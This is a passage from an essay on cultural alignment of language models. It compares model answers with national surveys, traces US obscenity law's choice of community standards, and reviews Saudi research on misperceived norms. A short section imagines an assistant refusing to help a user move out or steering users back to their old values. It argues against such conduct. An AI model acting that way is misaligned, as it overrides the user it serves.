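On religious values, the models' consensus matched the people's on every question in five ethnically diverse countries and on 80 per cent of questions in five more homogeneous ones. But the models' answers were more alike than people's, with a single set of answers explaining about 17 percentage points more of the variation. The models' answers were also more alike than people's on science and technology, but they matched fewer than half of the people's shared answers. On happiness and well-being in the homogeneous countries, the models'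 consensus was 31 points weaker than the people's. A model can therefore reproduce a country's typical answer but overstate or understate how many people share it.

The sixty sets of answers come from ten models answering six times each, so they are not equivalent to answers from sixty people. The method can also show consensus in a country split into opposing camps. Suppose half the population answers four questions 5, 1, 5, 1 and the other half answers 1, 5, 1, 5. Because the two patterns are exact opposites, a single pattern explains all the correlations, with a plus sign for one camp and a minus sign for the other. The formula that Pothugunta and Lalor use to weight people ignores the sign, so it would indicate complete consensus on an answer of 3 to every question, even though nobody answered 3. Real populations are rarely divided so neatly, but a strong consensus on this measure does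 not rule out a split.

### People agree least about their own country

The daughter has to choose between a custom and her own wishes, which surveys of values do not ask people to do. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) test language models on such conflicts with a test called PACT. Each of its 318,720 cases describes a situation, a local custom and a preference for doing something else, such as starting to eat while the food is hot instead of waiting for the host. The model has to choose between the two.

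The country in the case shifted the models' choices by 7.8 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for age and 0.7 per cent for gender. Models favoured people's own preferences more often in Western and Latin American settings than in South Asian, East Asian or Middle Eastern ones. Some of this variation may come from the customs in the test, which vary by country, rather than from what the models associate with the country's name. The choice of model mattered more than country, age or gender. On one half of the test, a small Llama model favoured the person's preference in about a third of cases, while a small Mistral model did so in fewer than one in a hundred.

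Borah and colleagues also presented 63 situations to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked participants what they would do themselves and what most people would consider appropriate. The second question comes close to measuring what Bicchieri calls a normative expectation, so the study covers social norms as well as values.

In one situation, a friend near the front of a queue at a Brazilian market waves someone forward. In different groups of Brazilian participants, 60 to 80 per cent thought most people would approve of joining the friend, but at most 20 per cent said they would do it themselves. The models nearly always chose to join the friend, which matched what participants thought others would approve of but not what they said they would do. A developer would have to decide which of the two counts as the local answer.

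People agreed least about situations in their own country, where about 80 per cent chose the more common answer, compared with 88 to 91 per cent for situations in other countries. One explanation is that people know the exceptions to their own customs. Another is that the instructions told participants which option followed the local custom, and someone who knows nothing else about a foreign country may choose that option.

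The 80 per cent figure also probably overstates agreement, because the researchers calculated it within small groups. If five people are chosen at random from an evenly divided population, on average 69 per cent of them will share the majority view among the five.

The models were poor at recognising which situations divide people. The highest correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's disagreement was 0.24. Telling a model to answer as a person of a given country, age and gender improved the match with human answers for some models and worsened it for others.

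### Describing people by their values

If a country's name is a crude guide, a developer could describe people by their values instead. Abels and colleagues first confirmed the problem with country names by telling a model to answer as the average person from a particular country. Its answers moved towards that country's position on the Inglehart–Welzel map but did not reach it, and they varied much less than those of real people.

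They then built what they call value-based personas. To simulate Moldova, they sampled Moldovan respondents from the World Values Survey and turned each person's answers on topics such as religion, authority and family into a short written description. A model answered each new question once per description, and they averaged its answers to get the prediction for Moldova.

The researchers tested value-based personas on ten countries and twelve models. In most combinations of model and country, the personas predicted the real national averages better than country names or descriptions by age, gender, education and similar characteristics. The improvement was largest for countries such as Ghana that appear little in the models' training data. Adding nationality to the personas made only a modest difference, which suggests that nationality mostly stands in for values that a developer could ask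 about directly.

The personas still gave less varied answers than people do, so Abels and colleagues adjusted the probability of each answer:

new probability of answer k ∝ p_k^(1/T) × e^(β r_k)

Here p_k is the model's original probability for the answer and r_k is the answer's number on the scale. A value of T above 1 evens out the probabilities, which makes rare answers more common, and β then shifts them so that the average answer stays the same. The adjusted answers were about as varied as real ones. But the researchers estimated T from other questions, so the adjustment produces a typical amount of disagreement and gives little information about whether a particular question divides the country.

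Abels and colleagues still used the national average as the standard, judging the personas by how well they predicted it. They warn that accurate predictions for a population do not imply accurate predictions for individuals. The method also needs survey answers from the country being studied, so it cannot replace asking people.

### Who speaks for the country

Surveys are designed to give each member of the population an equal chance of being heard. Some tests instead use statements from institutions, so the norms they test are those of the institutions. *Benchmarking Multi-National Value Alignment for Large Language Models* (Shi, Ju and colleagues, 2025) introduces NaVAB, a benchmark for the values of China, the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany. Its Chinese sources include the foreign ministry, the *People's Daily* and Hong Kong government press releases. The American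 sources are CNN and *The New York Times*, and the only British source is the BBC. The French sources are assorted news websites, and the German source is a collection called German-PD-Newspapers. If "PD" means public domain, as it usually does, many of those newspapers are probably decades old.

NaVAB therefore takes its norms mostly from the state for China and from two private news organisations for the United States. If a model scores differently for the two countries, the difference may come from the type of source rather than the country.

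Shi and colleagues used GPT-4 to extract value statements from the articles and found that some statements from the same country contradicted each other. They considered this inconsistent with "the expectation of value coherence". In a step called Conflict Reduction, they removed statements that departed significantly from the dominant stance, repeated the process for five rounds and had people check that the remaining statements did not conflict. This makes the benchmark more consistent by removing minority views within a country before anyone tests a model.

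The deletion also undermines Shi and colleagues' conclusion that individuals largely share the values of their country's official media. They based this on the finding that models matched statements by people quoted in the news about as well as they matched the outlets' own views. But the outlets had chosen whom to quote, and the researchers had already removed the statements that disagreed most.

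Pistilli and colleagues gathered the 699 statements in the CIVICS dataset by hand from governments, institutions, civil rights groups and news agencies. Each takes a clear position on LGBTQI rights, immigration, social welfare, disability rights or surrogacy. The researchers chose statements in five languages they know well, and say they emphasised a rights-based approach. Coverage is uneven, with 101 statements from Turkey and 15 from the United Kingdom. Five of the researchers, all of them White and living in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union, labelled the values in each statement.

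A civil rights group's appeal shows that some people in a country hold a view, but not that the majority or the government does. This limitation matters less for CIVICS than it would for NaVAB, because Pistilli and colleagues use the statements to study how models' reactions vary by topic and language, not to grade models against a national answer. A developer who treated the Turkish statements as Turkey's norms would be misusing them.

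In Pitkin's terms, a random survey sample offers descriptive representation, and an elected government can claim authorised representation. The editors of the BBC and *The New York Times* can claim neither. Their reporting may be good evidence of what people in their countries think, but someone would have to check it against a survey.

### How far to trust the average

All these tests assume that a model has fairly stable answers to compare with people's. Wightman and colleagues cite a finding by Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) that models were relatively consistent on questions about values, but their own results were mixed. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times to 77 per cent of the questions, while DeepSeek V4 did so for 15 per cent. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the models' answers, DeepSeek V4's overall alignment score varied between about 0.59 and 0.65. The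 differences between groups and between countries stayed much the same, so they are more reliable than any model's absolute score. The researchers did not test other wordings of the questions or other languages.

The format of a question can greatly change a model's answers. When Borah and colleagues asked models what they would personally do, a small OLMo model chose the custom 42 per cent of the time when it was option A and 88 per cent when it was option B. The small Llama model barely changed, at 77 and 78 per cent. In NaVAB's multiple-choice questions about quoted views, GPT-4 picked the statement attributed to China over its opposite 92.5 per cent of the time. When GPT-4 answered the same questions in its own words, a GPT model acting as judge found its answer closer to the Chinese statement only 50.9 per cent of the time. Chatbot users mostly ask open questions, so the multiple-choice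 figure is weak evidence of what they would read.

Defenders of the national average can still argue that it is a reasonable first test. The data already exist for dozens of countries, and a large gap is a sign that something is wrong. Country also explains a good deal of how well models match people, as the European results show, and the differences between countries remain after adjusting for people's circumstances. There is a mathematical argument too. If distance is squared, a model's average distance from the people of a country splits into two parts:

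average squared distance from individuals = (gap from the country's average)² + variance within the country

Closing the gap between the model's answer and the country's average therefore always brings the model closer to people overall, as measured by average squared distance. Suppose the average answer on a five-point question is 2.5, the standard deviation is 1.2 and the model answers 4. The average squared distance between the model's answer and people's answers is 1.5² + 1.2² = 3.69. Moving the model's answer to the average would reduce this to 1.44, a drop of 61 per cent.

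The same formula shows that the average is of little use as a target once the model is close to it. If the model already answers 2.8, moving it to 2.5 reduces the squared distance by only 6 per cent, because nearly all of that distance comes from disagreement among the people. A developer can use the average to find out that a model is closer to Swedes than to Bulgarians, but needs the full spread of Bulgarian answers to tell whether moving the model towards Bulgaria's average would bring it closer to most Bulgarians or leave it between two opposing groups.

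## American obscenity law: choosing which community sets the standard

American courts were choosing which community's norms to apply long before anyone compared a chatbot with a survey average. The US Constitution does not protect obscenity, which roughly means sexual material that goes too far, and juries decide what goes too far by applying "contemporary community standards". Publishers can go to prison for misjudging those standards, so lawyers have argued for decades about which community sets them.

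The U.S. Supreme Court made community standards part of the constitutional test for obscenity in *Roth v. United States* (1957). Some American courts had followed an English rule of 1868, under which they could judge a book obscene because of a single passage's effect on the most susceptible readers. The Court asked instead whether the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the main theme of the whole work appeals to "prurient interest", meaning a lustful or shameful interest in sex. The community standard therefore began as a protection for publishers. The trial judge had told Roth's jurors to consider the whole community, including "the religious and the irreligious", but the Court did not define that community's boundaries.

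### The nation or somewhere smaller

Seven years later, in *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the conviction of Nico Jacobellis, a cinema manager in Cleveland Heights, Ohio. He had shown *Les Amants*, a French film with an explicit love scene in the last reel. The film had played in about 100 of the larger American cities, including two others in Ohio. A majority voted to reverse the conviction, but no more than two justices agreed on the reason.

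Justice William Brennan, who had also written the Court's opinion in *Roth*, argued that "community" meant society at large, so the standard had to be national. The Constitution protects speech nationwide, and he saw no reason for that protection to vary by county. He also thought that a conviction in one town would deter sellers elsewhere, because few would risk prosecution to find out whether the next town was more tolerant. Chief Justice Earl Warren disagreed, writing that nobody could prove what the national standard was and that it was unreasonable to expect local courts to guess.

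Warren's view prevailed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973). Miller had mailed brochures advertising sexually explicit books and a film. Five of them reached a restaurant in Newport Beach, where the manager and his mother opened the envelope and complained to the police. By five votes to four, the Court approved an instruction to apply the standards of California and set out the test that courts still use. A work is obscene only if it meets all three conditions:

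1. The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to prurient interest.
2. The work shows sexual conduct, which state law must specifically define, in a patently offensive way.
3. The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the first two conditions raise questions of fact, and that the country is too big and diverse for a single answer. He added that juries had always drawn on the standards of their own communities, and that people in Maine or Mississippi did not have to accept what Las Vegas tolerated. In a footnote, he answered Justice Brennan's point about frightened sellers by arguing that a national standard also suppresses speech, because material that fails it becomes unavailable even in places that would accept it.

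Most of these reasons also count against a statewide standard in California. The state had about 20 million people, and a juror in Orange County had little direct knowledge of what people in San Francisco would tolerate. The prosecution's expert on the state's standards was a police officer who had surveyed the state and had given expert evidence 26 times in the previous year. Burger's argument supports using a unit smaller than the nation, but not specifically the state.

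### A community without a boundary

A year later, in *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court decided that a judge did not have to tell jurors which community's standards to apply. A jury in Albany, Georgia, had convicted a cinema manager for showing *Carnal Knowledge*, which many critics had listed among the ten best films of 1971. The trial judge had told the jurors to apply "community standards" without naming the community. One juror could therefore have Albany in mind and another the whole of Georgia, and nobody could tell from the verdict.

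The justices nevertheless reversed the conviction, because they watched the film and decided that no jury could lawfully find it patently offensive. They added that a conviction for depicting a woman with a bare midriff could not stand even if a properly instructed jury was unanimous. A community can therefore apply its own standard only to material explicit enough to fall outside a national minimum of protection.

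The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamling v. United States* (1974), decided on the same day, dealt with federal trials. The defendants had mailed a brochure advertising an illustrated edition of a presidential commission's report on obscenity. The trial judge in San Diego told the jury to apply national standards, and referred to them 18 times by Justice Brennan's count. The Court said that jurors should have drawn on their knowledge of the area they came from, in this case the federal district covering San Diego and Imperial counties. It upheld the convictions anyway because it thought the mistake had probably made no difference.

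The defence had offered evidence about that area. Virginia Carlsen, a student, had shown the brochure to people around San Diego. According to the defence lawyers, a substantial majority of the 718 people she interviewed said it should be generally available. The judge excluded the survey because it covered only one city and the standard was then national. The Supreme Court later upheld the convictions under a local standard without ordering a new trial in which jurors could hear about the survey. Carlsen's sample may not have represented the area well, because she approached people as she went around it. But her survey was direct evidence on a question that the jurors otherwise had to answer largely from their own impressions.

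The jury wasn't a perfect sample either, because officials had last refilled the pool of potential jurors from voter lists in 1968, almost four years earlier, and nobody under 24 could serve. The defence offered evidence that young adults were more tolerant of such material and asked to delay the trial by about a month, when the pool would include people as young as 21. The judge refused, and the justices upheld the refusal because nobody had excluded young people on purpose and any list goes out of date. This is a reasonable answer to a charge of discrimination, but the ruling still let an older group estimate the standard of a community that included the young.

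In 1977 the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether an elected legislature could settle the local standard. Prosecutors had charged a man under federal law with mailing obscene material within Iowa, when Iowa's own law banned such material only for minors. The Court held that the state's law was not conclusive evidence of what Iowans found offensive, and that this remained a question for the jury. In Pitkin's terms, the decision went to jurors, who could at best resemble Iowa's people, rather than to legislators, who had authority to speak for them. The Court also held that the judge could refuse to ask potential jurors how they understood their community's standards.

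### Serious value is not a local question

The third condition in *Miller* does not mention community standards, and a later case established that this was deliberate. Detectives in Rockford, Illinois, had bought magazines from attendants at adult bookshops. The trial judges told the juries to assess the magazines, including their value, by the views of ordinary adults in Illinois. In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this instruction was unconstitutional. The majority said jurors should ask whether a reasonable person would find serious value in a work, which is possible even if only a minority of the population finds serious value in it.

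This division makes sense because whether a picture offends people in Rockford depends on who lives there, while a novel's literary merit doesn't change when someone takes it across a state line. The rule also protects a minority within a community without having to define it as a separate community. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that a majority may not dictate to groups such as art critics, literary scholars and scientists what value they can find in a work.

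The reasonable person is hypothetical, so nobody can ask what that person thinks. Justice Antonin Scalia joined the ruling but thought it impossible to assess artistic value objectively, since accomplished people have found art in the replica of a soup can. Blackmun also quoted a dissenter's fear that jurors would assume the majority was more reasonable than the minority. If they do, local opinion will still decide the question.

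### Can jurors estimate their neighbours' standards?

On the first two conditions, jurors are not supposed to apply their own standards. The judge in *Hamling* told them not to condemn material by their own standards if they knew those were stricter than most people's, and not to excuse it if they knew theirs were more tolerant. Jurors are therefore asked for something close to what Bicchieri calls a normative expectation, a belief about what other people find acceptable. The "average person" standard makes this harder in a divided community. If half the adults in a county would allow a film and half would ban it, there is no typical view for jurors to estimate.

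*Texas Monthly* described a Houston jury of six that split three to three over whether a cinema manager had broken the state's obscenity law by showing *Deep Throat*. It was the second jury in less than three months that could not agree about his films, and the district attorney announced that he would stop trying to prosecute the film. If a county is evenly divided and each juror reports a personal view, six jurors will split three to three about 31 per cent of the time and all agree only about 3 per cent of the time. The deadlock is what one would expect if Houston was divided, but it does not prove that it was.

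In *Estimating Community Standards*, Linz, Donnerstein and colleagues (1991) recruited a cross-section of residents of Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte. They randomly assigned people to see either sexually explicit material named in criminal indictments (five films and a magazine) or an unrelated film for comparison. Most said the indicted material did not appeal to a shameful, morbid or unhealthy interest in sex, and most thought it did not go beyond what the average adult in the county would tolerate.

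*Discrepancies Between the Legal Code and Community Standards for Sex and Violence* (Linz, Donnerstein and colleagues, 1995) reports a similar result from a representative sample in western Tennessee. Residents who watched films charged in an obscenity case found them neither prurient nor patently offensive. If these samples reflect local opinion, prosecutors were charging people for material that met the local standard.

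The samples probably make both places look more tolerant than they were. In Tennessee, the researchers telephoned households at random and asked people whether they might be willing to watch sexually explicit films, and people who object to such films are more likely to refuse. Suppose 60 per cent of viewers tolerate a film, but half of the people invited refuse to watch it. In the extreme case where everyone who refused would have objected, only 30 per cent of the community tolerates the film. Random assignment cannot correct for the bias from refusals, because it only makes groups of people who agreed to take part comparable with each other.

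Even if a community has a clear standard, few of its members may know what it is. When researchers asked a random sample of adults to judge their community's standards, each person's own standard best predicted their answer. However, a survey in a southern community found little consistency between people's own standards and those they attributed to their community.

These findings are compatible. If everybody believes they are somewhat more tolerant than other people, their own standards will perfectly predict their estimates of other people's standards, yet nobody's estimate will match their own view. A jury of tolerant people could then convict a bookseller on behalf of neighbours who are just as tolerant. Researchers have since measured this kind of mistake about other people's opinions in Saudi Arabia.

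A good survey could correct such a mistake, but the Supreme Court's rules do not require one. Prosecutors can put the film or magazine in evidence and leave the jurors to supply the standard. In *United States v. Various Articles of Obscene Merchandise*, a federal appeals court noted that the materials themselves give no information about the standards by which a jury should judge them. Judges have also sometimes kept surveys and experts from juries. *Emasculating the Defense in Obscenity Cases* (Sordillo, 1990) discusses this practice. In one North Carolina case, an appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had not let an expert say whether four magazines exceeded what the community would tolerate.

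### How the strictest place can govern everyone

A local standard works best when a seller can choose where to sell, which is difficult for anyone who sells by post. In 1958 Congress allowed prosecutors to charge a sender of obscene material in any district where it was posted, arrived or passed through. In his dissent in *Hamling*, Justice Brennan warned that national distributors would have to satisfy the standards of "every hamlet into which their goods may wander". He expected them to censor themselves, which would deprive people in tolerant places of material they had a right to see. The majority answered that distributors already faced different obscenity laws in different states. Prosecutions of national distributors continued. Schauer's *Reflections on "Contemporary Community Standards"* starts from a group of these prosecutions and calls the standard an "irrelevant concept" in its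 subtitle.

Suppose five towns of equal size tolerate material up to levels 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8 on a scale of explicitness. If a publisher can send a different edition to each town, local standards give every town what it accepts. A national standard set at the average, 5.6, bars material that the three most tolerant towns would accept and allows material that the two strictest reject. But if the publisher can produce only one edition and cannot keep it out of any town, local standards limit it to level 2 everywhere. Four towns then lose material they would accept, compared with three under the national standard. Burger's reply to Justice Brennan in *Miller* is therefore right about bookshops, which stay in one town, but not about media that reach every town at once.

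Computer networks made it common to distribute the same material to every community. In *United States v. Thomas* (1996), a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of Robert and Carleen Thomas, a California couple who ran an electronic bulletin board for paying members. A postal inspector in Memphis, Tennessee, had joined under a false name and downloaded images, which a Memphis jury judged by local standards. The Thomases argued that the relevant community was the people who met online. The court saw no need to redefine community in this case, because the couple approved each member and could have turned away people from places with strict standards.

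Linz and colleagues found that residents of western Tennessee, which includes Memphis, were fairly tolerant of the charged films. A place can therefore seem strict because of its prosecutors or juries even when most of its residents are tolerant. If so, the standard that ends up governing everyone may not be the one held by most people in the place it comes from.

Publishers on the early web usually had less control over their audience than the Thomases did. *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2002) concerned a federal law against commercial web material harmful to minors. Like obscenity law, it relied on community standards. A lower court had blocked the law because publishers could not keep their pages out of communities with strict standards. The Supreme Court held, eight to one, that this problem alone did not make the law unconstitutional, but the eight justices disagreed about why.

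Justice Clarence Thomas thought publishers who wanted to avoid strict communities could use a different medium. Justices Sandra Day O'Connor and Stephen Breyer favoured a national standard, and Breyer warned that local standards would give the most puritan communities a "heckler's Internet veto" over the rest of the country. Justice Anthony Kennedy and two others wanted the lower court to determine first how much speech the law covered and how much standards varied. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, arguing that a test that had once protected speakers from the least tolerant people now threatened those speakers. The law never took effect.

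*United States v. Kilbride* (2009) concerned two men who had sent unsolicited pornographic emails in bulk. The federal appeals court for the western states read the separate opinions in *Ashcroft* together and concluded that a national standard applies to obscenity on the internet. It still upheld the convictions because the law had been unclear at the time of the trial. A different appeals court rejected this reasoning a year later, so which community's standard applied to online material came to depend partly on where prosecutors brought the case.

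A national standard is also harder for jurors to estimate. Jurors in Arizona know little about opinion in Vermont and will probably rely on what they know of Arizona. O'Connor accepted this in *Ashcroft* but expected verdicts to vary less than they would if each jury applied an explicitly local standard. That is plausible, though nobody had measured it.

AI developers can face the same problem if a model applies a restriction meant for one country to users in others. A company that can vary its answers by location is closer to the bookshop, while one that trains a single model to behave the same everywhere is closer to the mail-order distributor.

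### Small units or large ones

The best argument for small units is that they leave fewer people living under a rule they oppose. Suppose 80 per cent of people in one county and 30 per cent in another of the same size would allow a magazine to be sold. Together, 55 per cent would allow it, so a single rule set by the majority would permit the sale, against the wishes of the other 45 per cent. If each county decides for itself, the first permits the sale and the second bans it, and only 25 per cent of the two counties' combined population live under a rule they oppose.

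However, the 30 per cent in the second county who would allow the sale were part of the majority in the larger unit and are now outvoted. The larger unit would have protected them but hidden the fact that most people around them disagreed. Neither size of unit protects everyone. Smaller units also give speakers more sets of rules to learn. The MPAA, the American film industry's trade association, urged Alaska's legislature to adopt a statewide standard because of the "enormous burden" of conflicting local ones. The association had a commercial interest in wider distribution, but the burden is real, and it falls most heavily on small publishers who can't afford a lawyer in every district.

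If smaller units are better because they fit their members better, the argument seems to extend past the county to the individual. By 1973 Justice Brennan had come close to this view and given up on a national standard. He argued that governments could protect children and adults who did not want to see sexual material, but could not suppress it altogether for adults who did. This rule would have protected the restaurant manager in Newport Beach, who had not asked for a brochure, and left the cinema audience in Albany alone.

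The objection is that some people care about what is sold in their town even if they never see it. In *Jacobellis*, Warren wrote of a right of the nation and the states "to maintain a decent society". Individuals cannot secure a decent society by staying away from the cinema, just as the daughter's parents cannot keep a custom alive by following it themselves while everyone else's children leave home. If that interest counts, someone has to decide how much of it justifies overruling a willing adult, and choosing a larger or smaller community does not settle this.

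## Saudi Arabia: when people misjudge what their neighbours believe

Jurors in American obscenity trials have to estimate what their neighbours tolerate. Husbands in Saudi Arabia make a similar estimate when they decide whether their wives should take a job. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found that most of the men they studied misjudged their neighbours' views.

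In 2017 only about 18 per cent of Saudi women were in the labour force. The law had stopped requiring a male guardian's permission in 2011, but many employers still asked for it, and by custom the husband usually had the final word. A husband who expects other men to disapprove may say no even if he has no objection himself. If most husbands do this, each sees the others keeping their wives at home and concludes that they object. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for a situation in which most people hold one view but wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite one.

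### The experiment in Riyadh

A survey company recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, the capital, drawing more heavily on poorer districts. All had some college education and a smartphone. In October 2017 the men came to a hotel in 17 groups of about 30. Each group came from one part of the city, and the average man knew 15 of the other 29 people in the room, so the people whose opinions he was guessing probably included members of his reference group.

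The men answered anonymously on their phones, in a questionnaire that included questions on the minimum wage and unemployment insurance. They said whether they agreed that "women should be allowed to work outside of the home". Each man then guessed how many of the other 29 in his group had agreed, and the best guesser in each group won a $20 gift card.

Overall, 87 per cent agreed, but the average guess was 63 per cent, and 72 per cent of the men guessed too low. The median guess was 67 per cent, so most men knew that a majority approved but underestimated its size. This is a milder error than pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense, in which people mistake a majority view for a minority one. The strict form appeared only months later, when the researchers asked about people in the men's neighbourhoods instead of those in the room. Men who had received no information then put support at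 44 per cent on average.

At the hotel, the researchers picked half of the men at random and showed them charts of how their own group had answered. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with employers. Three to five months later, the company called the men again. The first row of the table covers all 500 men, and the other rows cover the 381 who gave usable answers in the later calls.

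| Outcome | Not informed | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife was working outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Would sign her up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% |
| Average guess of neighbours' support | 43.9% | 56.6% |

The difference in employment could easily be due to chance. The difference in interviews is statistically significant but is based on 11 wives in one group and 2 in the other, and the husbands reported all the later figures. Bursztyn and colleagues also could not fully separate the effect of changed beliefs from the effect of the job service, which emailed vacancies every week to those who had signed up.

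The sign-ups fit the theory fairly well. Among men who had not overestimated support, information raised the sign-up rate from 21 to 34 per cent. Among those who had, the rate fell slightly, from 31 to 28 per cent. However, the contrast between the two groups was not statistically significant.

Even among the informed men, 68 per cent took the gift card. Fear of the neighbours' disapproval can therefore explain only some of the reluctance. A man can think women should be allowed to work and still not want his own wife to, and she may not want the job either. About two-thirds of the wives already worked, nearly all of them from home.

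A later experiment tested women directly instead of relying on husbands' reports. A Saudi survey company offered 291 women in three cities a one-day job interviewing people. They could do the interviews by telephone from home for 200 riyals or work in shopping malls for 240 riyals plus travel costs. Before they chose, a randomly chosen half heard that 82 per cent of young married men in a national survey approved of women working outside the home. Of the women who heard this, 33 per cent chose the malls and 27 per cent turned up, compared with 18 and 15 per cent of the others. One day's work is a small commitment, but the attendance records show that the information changed women's behaviour as well as their stated choices.

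### Were the men telling the truth?

The men might have claimed to approve only because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it, in which case their guesses about each other might have been right. To test this, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 married men aged 18 to 35 across the country in early 2018. One group saw three statements about labour policy and reported only how many they agreed with. Another group did the same with those three statements plus the one about women. Suppose the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.7. About 80 per cent of the men must then support the extra statement, though almost nobody has revealed his own view of it.

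This method put support at 80 per cent, compared with 82 per cent when people were asked directly. Men in this survey also underestimated support, by 25 points on average. Approval was already common in 2010–2011, including among men over 35. In a survey of about 700 Saudi men from that period, 77 per cent overall and 74 per cent of those over 35 agreed that a married woman could work outside the home.

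Lack of conversation may help the mistake persist. In a survey of 703 married men in 2020, those who discussed the subject very often with male friends and relatives estimated support at 80 per cent, close to the true figure of 84, while those who discussed it very rarely estimated 44 per cent. But the cause could also run the other way, because a man who thinks his friends are conservative has a reason not to raise the subject.

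Students make similar mistakes. *Information and Social Norms* reports that female students at a large Saudi university underestimated how many of their peers expected to work, and that learning the true figure raised their own expectations of working. Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang (2023) found that male and female students underestimated support for women working outside the home. But the students were less supportive when asked how a woman's job affects her family and children, and they did not exaggerate each other's doubts on those questions. The misunderstanding is therefore more about whether women should be allowed to work than about whether mothers should.

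### How common are such mistakes?

In *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (2024), Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues surveyed 66,214 people in 60 countries and asked a random half whether women should have the freedom to work outside the home. A majority agreed in every country, with an average of 91 per cent, but people in every country underestimated that support, by 21 points on average. They underestimated men's support by 29 points and women's by 13.

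The other half were asked whether governments and companies should give women priority when hiring for leadership positions. People often err in the opposite direction on this question, and they overestimated support for the policy in 20 countries, by as much as 20 points in Poland. Canadians believed that almost 70 per cent of Canadian women supported it, when only a minority did.

One tendency can produce both errors. People overestimate the size of whichever side is smaller, which pulls their guesses towards 50 per cent:

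average guess = actual support + θ × (50 − actual support)

Here θ is the strength of the pull. If θ is 0.4, people guess 74 per cent when actual support is 90, and 38 per cent when it is 30. Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues' full model also accounts for people assuming that others share their views, which works against this pull, and exaggerating differences between men and women. Careless guessing could produce a similar pattern, since nobody can guess above 100, but the pattern remained when the researchers dropped all answers of exactly 0, 50 or 100. The researchers suggest that news coverage of "both sides", vocal minorities and outdated impressions may all contribute.

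People can underestimate support for climate action so badly that they mistake a majority for a minority. In 2021 and 2022, interviewers asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69 per cent said yes, but on average people guessed that only 43 per cent of their compatriots would. The average guess was too low in all 125 countries. Saying yes didn't commit anyone to paying, so some respondents may have guessed how many people would actually pay rather than how many would say yes. People who guessed higher were also more willing to contribute themselves, although this may partly be because people assume others think as they do.

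### Which is the norm?

Suppose most people in a town privately reject a rule but believe their neighbours support it. Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues treat people's own views as the actual norm and their beliefs about each other's views as the perceived norm. On Bicchieri's definition, the rule can still be a real norm, and people are mistaken only about what their neighbours think of it.

The case for counting the shared expectation as the local norm is that it determines what happens to someone who breaks the rule. A woman who takes a job may lose friends even if few of them object, because those who privately approve may join in the gossip to hide their approval. If she learns from a poll that they approve, that will not protect her unless they also learn that about each other. The expectation may also be accurate for the people who matter most to her. If 13 per cent of men disapprove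 and her father-in-law is one of them, the other 87 per cent may not help her much.

The case for going by people's private views is that they would endorse those views if they could speak freely. A town governed by rules its members accept would drop this rule. Anyone who enforces it out of respect for the town is imposing a rule that most people there do not want, because they are mistaken about what those people want.

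One objection is that people's private views are not always well thought out. The Saudi students supported women's work in general but had doubts about its effects on families, so a researcher could report a liberal or a conservative private view by choosing the question. This is a reason to ask several questions, but it does not give the mistaken expectation more authority. Researchers need to know the expectation to predict what will happen to a woman who breaks the rule, but it does not show that her community is entitled to bind her. That claim requires evidence that the community's members accept the rule, which their false beliefs about each other do not provide.

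### Describing, advising and enforcing

An assistant can describe a norm, advise on the consequences of breaking it, or enforce it. When the 24-year-old asks about renting a flat in another city, the assistant could describe the norm by telling her that many families expect unmarried daughters to live at home. It could advise her by asking which relatives might cut her off and whether she depends on them for money. It would be enforcing the norm if it urged her to stay or refused to help her look for flats. Only describing and advising are appropriate where most people privately reject the rule, and both depend on accurate information.

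People who hide an opinion from their friends are unlikely to publish it, so the text that language models learn from may contain the same mistake that neighbours make about each other's beliefs. If a chatbot tells thousands of users that people in their country disapprove of working wives, each user has one more reason to believe it and to keep quiet if they disagree.

Such reports could affect what people believe about those close to them. Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues asked roughly 500 Texans to estimate support for giving women priority in hiring, then told some of them the true national figures. Those who learned that men's support was 11 points higher than they had thought raised their estimates for men in Texas, and for their male co-workers, by nearly 8 points. A chatbot's claim about a whole country could have a similar effect, even if it were false.

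A better answer would state separately that more than 80 per cent of young married Saudi men in a 2018 survey thought women should be allowed to work outside the home, and that most of them underestimated how many others agreed. It should add that the survey is only weak evidence of what her own relatives think.

Correcting these mistakes can favour one political side. In Poland, the same kind of correction would mean telling people that giving women priority in hiring is less popular than they think, which could weaken support for it. Alkhuzam and colleagues found that correcting students' underestimate of support for working women made one of their related beliefs less favourable. Governments also have an interest in what citizens believe about each other. A Saudi state fund helped pay for the Riyadh research, and the company in the hiring experiment told all the women that it supported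 the government's plan to bring more women into work. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but an assistant that corrected only the mistakes a government disliked would be campaigning for that government.

### Could assistants slow the change of norms?

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) examines a different way of holding people back. Suppose a personal assistant learns its user's values and tailors its conversation to those values. If the user's circumstances change, the assistant keeps steering them back towards their earlier values.

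In their mathematical model, three things move: the user's values, the assistant's record of those values, and the values that would suit current conditions best. The user learns from experience but also feels the pull of the record, and the record gradually catches up with the user. If conditions change at a steady speed v, the user eventually trails behind them by a constant distance:

lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

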